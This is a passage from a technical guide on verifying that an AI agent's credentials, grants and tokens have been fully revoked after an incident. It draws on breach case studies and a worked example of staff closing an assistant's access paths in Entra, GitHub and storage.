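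Hyperagent therefore still asked users to sign in to each provider and look for leftover access. In a Google account, they had to look for Composio's name, not Hyperagent's. Hyperagent also warned that disconnecting an account on its settings page deleted its copy of the credential but didn't revoke access at the provider.

Hyperagent told users that neither company could cancel API keys, and gave Vercel keys as an example. About an hour later, Composio announced that it had revoked Vercel keys. Users who followed Hyperagent's advice lost nothing, because they needed new keys anyway.

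Two other Composio customers also described their clean-up cautiously. According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Composio first indicated that Hatz was unaffected, then late on 23 May advised all users to replace their keys and reset every connection. Hatz revoked keys for all connected accounts "where possible". Mintlify, which makes documentation software, revoked its own Composio credentials but said only that it had "attempted" to revoke its customers'. Its GitHub and GitLab connections were safe because it had never given them to Composio.

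### Why the clean-ups fell short

None of these companies started with a complete list of what the intruder could use. Cloudflare left out four credentials because it was mistaken about them. Salesloft started with the service where the theft was discovered, although the intruder had been inside a system that also stored tokens for other services. After a break-in like that, it is safer to start with a list of everything the system stored and remove an item only when there is evidence that it is safe.

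The list can also grow during an incident. Within two hours of confirming a breach in May 2026, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced or suspended all the credentials it knew were affected, but it needed another 22 hours to compile the final list. An intruder can also add routes that a list made before the intrusion would not include, such as the employee account at Cloudflare and the guest user at Salesloft.

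Copies of credentials turned up in support cases, source code, environment variables and a cache, which people wouldn't usually treat as password stores. Revoking the token that let an intruder read this material doesn't cancel the credentials in it. Responders need to search everything the intruder could read and replace the secrets they find. Cloudflare did this in both of its incidents. In 2023 it even replaced secrets that the intruder could have obtained only in strongly encrypted form.

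Composio lost API keys that it held for its users, but in most cases only the user or the provider could revoke them. An organisation can avoid some of this trouble by recording, when it connects an agent, who can revoke each credential and how. It can also choose OAuth over a fixed key where a service offers both.

No one reported finding the missed access in any of the four incidents by testing old credentials after the first clean-up. Cloudflare was alerted only because the intruder made a conspicuous change, and Context.ai relied on another company's investigation. A more careful intruder might have kept access longer.

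### How far to trust the companies' reports

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing their own failures, often while customers were deciding whether to leave, so they had an incentive to emphasise the damage they contained. Their technical details are still valuable because nobody else had the same logs. Embarrassing admissions, such as Cloudflare's that it missed four credentials, are especially believable.

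Early reports are the least reliable. Cloudflare announced in October 2023 that it had contained the Okta attack, and Google's further investigation contradicted Salesloft's assurance about customers who didn't use Salesforce. Composio revised its bulletin several times in a few days. An investigator should save a dated copy of each version and check for changes again before closing the case.

A finding of "no evidence of misuse" is only as reliable as the logs behind it, and the reports rarely describe those logs in full. The 700 organisations cited in the Drift case are those potentially affected. Vercel doesn't say how many of its customers were affected.

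Outside investigators help, but the affected companies usually hire them and publish the results. CrowdStrike confirmed Cloudflare's account of the 2023 intrusion and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. Google's investigation of the Drift intrusion is somewhat more independent because Google wasn't a Drift customer, but the intruder had used Drift's tokens to read mail in Google's own service.

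These incidents can't show how often clean-ups fail, because companies have little reason to publish detailed accounts of clean-ups that worked and can't report remaining access they never noticed.

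## Checking what access remains

To check a clean-up, an investigator goes back through the list of access paths and marks each one closed, open or unknown, much like the three outcomes that Zhu and Wang's verifier returns. One kind of evidence is rarely enough. A grant can disappear from the directory while a token issued under it still works, and a test request can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the clean-up. Six steps together give a fairly reliable answer:

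| Step | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the configuration with the saved copy | Which grants, roles and keys have gone, and which are new | It doesn't cover tokens already issued or records that nobody saved |
| 2. Confirm each revocation with the provider | The provider has recorded the change | The change may not have reached every server |
| 3. Try a harmless read by each path | Whether the path worked at that time and from that place | A refusal may come from a network rule; a success may come from an old token |
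| 4. Wait out the longest token lifetime | Old access tokens have expired | The estimate may be too short, and many keys never expire |
| 5. Test again | Whether the path works without an old token | The agent may have a path that nobody tested |
| 6. Watch the logs | Whether anyone uses or restores the access | An empty log may mean that nobody turned logging on |

A path is closed when its record is gone or disabled, the provider confirms the change, and an attempt to use the path fails for the expected reason after the change has had time to take effect. It is open if it still works after that time, or if nobody has removed the grant, role or credential behind it. Otherwise its status is unknown, including when nobody could test it.

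### Comparing the configuration with the saved copy

Staff run the same queries that they used before the clean-up and match the results by identifier, because two secrets can have the same name. For an application that the company registered itself, part of the comparison might look like this:

```
record                    before     after
delegated grant           present    gone
application permission    present    present
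secret 5d0c3b7e           present    gone
secret 91ac20f4           absent     present
```

The grant and the old secret are gone, as intended. The application permission remains, so somebody either forgot it or chose to leave it on a disabled application. The new secret could be the replacement that staff created, or an intruder could have added it. *Remove Adversary Certificates and Rotate Secrets for Applications and Service Principals* (2025), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, suggests using existing change records to tell routine replacements from unusual ones.

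The comparison should cover credentials on both the application's registration and its service principals, because Microsoft's playbook has responders remove old ones from both.

Entra may soon make these checks easier. *Troubleshoot Revoked Credentials*, from Daily.Entra.News, an automated tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports a new guide to the `tokenRevocations` property. Investigators can read this property on applications and service principals through the beta version of Microsoft Graph.

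Items that appear in both copies deserve as much attention as the changes, because one of them may be an access path that nobody recognised the first time.

### Confirming each revocation with the provider

Only the company that issued a credential can confirm that it has revoked it. A connector service's "disconnected" label is not confirmation from GitHub.

GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* says that a user's security log may show an `oauth_authorization.destroy` event after a token expires or is revoked. The event doesn't show which of these happened, but GitHub can't restore the token in either case. Because the event may not appear, its absence doesn't prove that the token still works.

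Entra gives clearer confirmation, but only when an application tries to use a revoked refresh token and gets error AADSTS50173. According to Microsoft, the error message includes the date of the grant and a cutoff date. The user's tokens issued before the cutoff are no longer valid. If the cutoff matches the date of the clean-up, the investigator can be fairly sure which action revoked the token.

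Access can also continue after it appears to have been removed. Microsoft warns that it can take a few minutes for an administrator's revocation of a user's sessions to take effect, and Leon's deleted Google keys kept working after they disappeared from the console.

### Interpreting a test request

A harmless read could be a request for a small file that staff created for the purpose. Sending the request with a script is better than asking the agent whether it can open the file, because the agent might answer from a saved copy or fail for an unrelated reason. A read doesn't test whether the agent can write, so if a path allows editing, staff also need a scratch file that they can safely change.

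Staff should test separately whether the agent can get a new token and whether services still accept tokens it already has. Existing tokens can keep working after staff disable an application, so someone who tests only for new ones could declare the clean-up finished too early.

The wording of a refusal helps explain why access was denied. The Entra entries in this table are based on Microsoft's list of error codes and its pages on revoked grants and deactivated applications.

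| Response | Likely cause | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AADSTS50173 from Entra | Someone revoked the grant, or the user's password changed | Strong, for that refresh token |
| A message that the owner disabled the application | Someone deactivated its registration | Strong, for new tokens |
| `invalid_client` from Entra | The application's secret or certificate is not valid | Covers only that credential |
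| `unauthorized_client` from Entra | The application is usually missing from the directory | Moderate |
| `invalid_grant` from Entra | The token is unusable, perhaps because the tester copied it badly | Weak without more detail |
| 401 from the service | The token has expired, is malformed or no longer has access | Weak without more detail |
| No reply, or "file not found" | The service is down or somebody moved the file | None |

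Two control requests make the result easier to trust. The first uses a credential that should work to request the same file. If that fails too, the problem is probably the service, the file or the network. The second uses a made-up token to show how the service responds to one that was never valid.

Network rules are a common reason for wrongly concluding that an agent has lost access. ERNW found that a token blocked outside a permitted network still worked inside it, so staff should test from the agent's own network if they can. Compass Security notes that Conditional Access doesn't cover outside companies' applications that sign in as themselves, so a rule that blocks the tester may not affect the agent.

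A successful request can also mislead. If the token was issued before the clean-up, the request doesn't show that the agent can get another. Staff can check the issue time inside the token if they can decode its format.

The request may also have succeeded through a different path. Dana's assistant could open her 40 SharePoint sites with either her consent or its own application permission. To test the application permission alone, staff should choose a file on one of the other 560 sites.

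One refusal is not enough, because a provider's servers don't all update together. Several requests over 20 or 30 minutes are a better test.

### Testing a token without keeping it

The most direct way to show that a token no longer works is to present it to the service. The tester has to keep a copy to do this, and if the revocation failed, someone could steal that copy and use it.

| Method | Needs the original token? | What it shows | Main weakness |
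|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Yes | Whether the authorization server considers the token active | The service that holds the data may not ask the server |
| The provider's list of grants or keys | No | Whether the record still exists | A deleted item may work for a while |
| A dedicated test credential | No | How the provider treats credentials of that kind | It doesn't show that the clean-up included the original |
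| Presenting the original | Yes | Whether the service still accepts it | Someone has to keep a copy |

Introspection doesn't touch any real data, but the tester still has to send the token. Some providers, including Entra, don't offer it. Insinuator notes that a server that supports introspection must list the introspection address in its public configuration document, so a team can check for it before an incident.

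Staff can test revocation without keeping a dangerous secret by creating a second key or a test user that can open only one harmless file. They revoke it in the same way as the real credential and send requests until they fail. This is the best way to measure the delay before revocation takes effect. The test won't show whether somebody revoked the wrong key, so staff also need the provider's list.

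Some access paths can't be tested with a harmless substitute. A test user's token can reasonably stand in for one that Dana's assistant obtained through her consent, but a test token for the assistant's application permission would itself allow access to all 600 sites.

For most access paths, the provider's list and a test credential are enough to check what remains. An access token rarely needs to be kept, because it expires by itself. Microsoft says Entra supplies the expiry time with the token, so an application can record it even if it can't decode the token. Keeping the original credential is most useful when it is a fixed key with no expiry date. In that case, one named person should keep it encrypted, test it with a script that displays only the response code, and destroy it on an agreed date.

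Anyone who has a fine-grained GitHub token can submit it to GitHub for revocation without signing in. A team that finds a stray copy can therefore submit it without first checking whether it still works, and then destroy the copy.

### Dana's assistant after the first clean-up

An outside company built Dana's assistant. At 10:00, staff at Dana's company delete her consent, revoke her Entra sessions and disconnect GitHub in the connector service. They have to delete the consent through Graph or PowerShell because the admin centre shows permissions that individual users granted but can't revoke them (Microsoft, *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications*).

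All these actions succeed. At 10:15, staff go through the five paths on their list:

- **(a) Dana's consent: unknown.** The assistant can't renew its access under this consent, but an access token that it got before 10:00 may still work.
- **(b) The application permission: open.** Nobody has changed it, so the assistant can still read all 600 sites, including Dana's 40.
- **(c) The storage role: open.** The assistant still belongs to the "Reporting tools" group.
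- **(d) Dana's GitHub token: open.** The assistant can't use it through the connector, but it works for anyone who has a copy.
- **(e) The customer-database key: open.** It is still in the assistant's settings file.

The assistant can probably still reach everything it could at 9:59, except GitHub. A test of only the three changes could easily have missed this, because the assistant's GitHub tool would have failed, and so would an attempt to renew access with Dana's old refresh token.

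### The second clean-up and the wait

At 11:00, staff take four more steps:

1. They disable the application in Entra.
2. They remove its storage role by taking it out of the "Reporting tools" group.
3. They revoke Dana's token at GitHub.
4. They replace the database key.

A reporting script uses the same database key, so staff give the script a new key and delete the old one. They also check that nobody has pasted the new key into the assistant's settings.

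Dana deletes the GitHub token herself. If she were away, an organisation administrator might be able to revoke it. Private DevOps' *GitHub credential revocation by token type* reports that since 18 August 2026 these administrators have been able to revoke one type of credential at a time, for example a user's personal access tokens but not her SSH keys.

CISA's sequence is to remove an intruder's certificates, replace the application's secrets, and only then revoke refresh tokens. If staff revoke the tokens first, an intruder who still has a working secret might use it to get new ones. Dana's company revoked her sessions an hour before it disabled the application. If she had signed in to the assistant at 10:30 and clicked through the consent page, the assistant would have a new grant and refresh token. Staff should therefore check for a new grant and revoke her sessions again.

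The revocation commands that CISA lists act on users, so they help with (a) but not with (b) or (c), where the assistant signs in as itself.

Existing access tokens are the remaining problem. Suppose Entra gave the assistant a storage token at 10:55 with a life of 75 minutes. If the storage service doesn't check back with Entra, it may accept the token for more than an hour after staff disabled the application:

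```
10:55 + 75 minutes = 12:10
```

Removing the role could end the access sooner, but staff shouldn't assume that it will.

They also won't usually know the exact lifetime. Microsoft gives each ordinary access token a random life of between 60 and 90 minutes, with an average of 75. A safe wait starts from the last moment when the assistant could have obtained a token and uses the longest life that the token could have:

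| Kind of access token | Longest default life | Latest expiry if issued at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 minutes | 12:30 |
| For clients such as Teams, in an organisation without Conditional Access | 2 hours | 13:00 |
| Long-lived CAE token | 28 hours | 15:00 the next day |

An organisation can set its own token lifetimes, so staff also need to check for such a policy. Dana's company uses Conditional Access, has no lifetime policy of its own and finds no CAE tokens for the assistant in Entra's sign-in logs, so it can test again after 12:30.

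CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* gives access tokens a default life of one hour and treats them as impossible to revoke. Someone who relied on it would test at noon, half an hour too soon, and wouldn't know that CAE can sometimes end a token early.

A tester who uses Graph Explorer, Microsoft's web page for trying out requests, may be sending an old token without realising it. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a Graph Explorer token, noticed during unrelated tests, that lasted about 24 hours.

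### The result at 12:45

Staff repeat the comparison and the tests at 12:45. By then they have also found two routes that were not on the original list.

| Path | 10:15 | 11:30 | 12:45 | Evidence at 12:45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Dana's consent | Unknown | Unknown | Closed | Entra has no grant and refuses sign-in; old tokens have expired |
| (b) Application permission | Open | Unknown | Closed | Entra refuses the disabled application; old tokens have expired |
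| (c) Storage role | Open | Unknown | Closed | The assistant has left the group and can't get a token |
| (d) GitHub token | Open | Closed | Closed | The token has gone from Dana's settings, and GitHub rejects a copy |
| (e) Database key | Open | Closed | Closed | The database repeatedly rejects the old key |
| GitHub webhook | Not yet found | Open | Open | One repository still sends updates to the assistant's maker |
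| Links to stored files | Not yet found | Unknown | Unknown | The storage service has no list of links |

The staff can't sign in as the assistant because its maker holds the secret, so they use the sign-in log instead. It shows that at 12:35 one of the assistant's scheduled jobs tried to get a token and Entra refused. Dana still had a copy of the GitHub token in her password manager. She tried it once, GitHub rejected it, and she deleted the copy.

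Path (b) is closed only while the application stays disabled. The permission is still in the directory, so an administrator who re-enabled the application would restore access to 600 sites. Staff already have a saved copy of the record, so they can safely remove the permission.

The webhook appeared in both the old and new lists of GitHub settings, but nobody had recognised its address. Someone with administrator rights over the repository can easily delete it.

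The links are harder to check. Suppose the storage service lets the assistant create links that open a file without a sign-in for up to seven days, and nobody had turned on file logging. Disabling the application doesn't cancel the links, and staff can't tell whether the assistant created any.

### How access comes back

Access can return after clean-up when somebody re-enables an application, restores a deleted one, adds a secret or consents again. Microsoft's playbook tells teams that disable or soft-delete an application to monitor Entra's audit log for signs that it has been re-enabled or restored. The playbook also lists the log entries for new credentials, permissions and consents, and Microsoft's deactivation guide covers reactivated registrations.

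| Change | Activity in the audit log | Detail to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Someone re-enables sign-in | Update service principal | "Account enabled" becomes true |
| Someone restores a deleted application | Add service principal | "Account enabled" becomes true |
| Someone reactivates a registration | Update application | `isDisabled` changes from true to false or null |
| Someone adds a secret or certificate | Update application – Certificates and secrets management | An unfamiliar credential |
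| Someone consents again | Consent to application | Who agreed, and whether it covers everyone |
| Someone adds an application permission | Add app role assignment to service principal | The permission and who granted it |

An alert should match on the application's identifier, because the display name can change. The audit log also records "Add service principal" when someone connects a new application. Daily.Entra.News reports that Microsoft has added properties to the log that show why a service principal appeared. Disabling and re-enabling a harmless application is a good way to test the alerts.

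The playbook also recommends checking an application's redirect addresses, where Entra sends users and their temporary codes after sign-in. An intruder could add an address, or register a domain that the application's owner had let expire. If an administrator later re-enabled the application, the intruder might receive the codes.

These alerts won't catch a secret that the assistant's maker adds in its own directory, because Dana's company can't see it. The sign-in log would still show the assistant trying to sign in.

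Renewed consent may be the most likely way for an ordinary agent to regain access, because an employee can reconnect it. Microsoft warns that removing a permission doesn't stop users from granting it again. While the assistant is disabled, Dana can't sign in to it through Entra, but she could still create another GitHub token. Staff should tell her why the assistant stopped working and consider restricting which applications employees can approve.

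Scheduled jobs can keep trying to run for weeks after they lose access. A failed attempt shows that the block works and that the job still needs to be removed. The job would probably start working again if somebody restored its access.

A cancellation message doesn't prove that a job is gone. Zhu and Wang note that MCP may take time to apply a cancellation, and that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. Staff should delete the job where it runs and then check that it doesn't run at its next scheduled time.

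Monitoring should last at least as long as the slowest likely way for access to return. Around five weeks would cover a monthly scheduled job and the 30 days in which somebody can restore a deleted Entra application. Staff need to export Entra's logs during that time, because older entries would otherwise expire.

### Closing an incident with unknowns

A team shouldn't close an incident while it knows that a path is open, so Dana's company has to remove the webhook first. That rule can't settle what to do about unknown paths, because the team may never get a definite answer about some of them. Composio's customers, for example, could not make Google revoke tokens after it had refused to.

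An organisation can be more flexible than Zhu and Wang's verifier about closing a case, but it should still write "unknown" in its records. Waiting helps only when something enforces a deadline, such as a service that rejects every link after seven days. If a key has no expiry date, a month without activity is very little evidence that the key no longer works.

An incident can reasonably be closed with an unknown outstanding if:

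- the team has tried the available ways to resolve it
- somebody has worked out the worst that the path could expose
- the team has reduced the possible damage where it can
- an alert or log would probably reveal any use of the path
- a named person has accepted the risk until a fixed date

A team can often reduce the damage by changing what a credential gives access to. If nobody can revoke a user's token, an administrator may be able to remove the user's own access to the files. If an agent might have copied a password, the team can change it.

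The person responsible for the data or system that the path could expose should decide whether to accept the risk. The response team can describe the risk but may be too eager to finish, and Dana has no authority to accept it for the company. If the path could expose customers' personal data, privacy or legal staff should be involved too. If the risk covers several departments, someone senior to all of them should make the decision.

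For the links, the record might look like this:

```
unknown:       links to files in the reporting storage account
worst case:    someone outside the company can open any file in it
reason:        no list of links; file logging was off
deadline:      11 December 2026, 12:30
monitoring:    file logging, on since 4 December, 11:20
accepted by:   M. Alvarez, owner of the storage account
```

The deadline is 12:30 on 11 December, seven days after the assistant could last have used an old token to create a link. Alvarez could end the uncertainty sooner by changing the key that signs the links, but that would also break links that other employees depend on. If the account contained payroll files, the disruption would probably be worth it. For ordinary sales reports, she might wait, and reopen the case if the new log shows anyone using a link that her staff didn't create.
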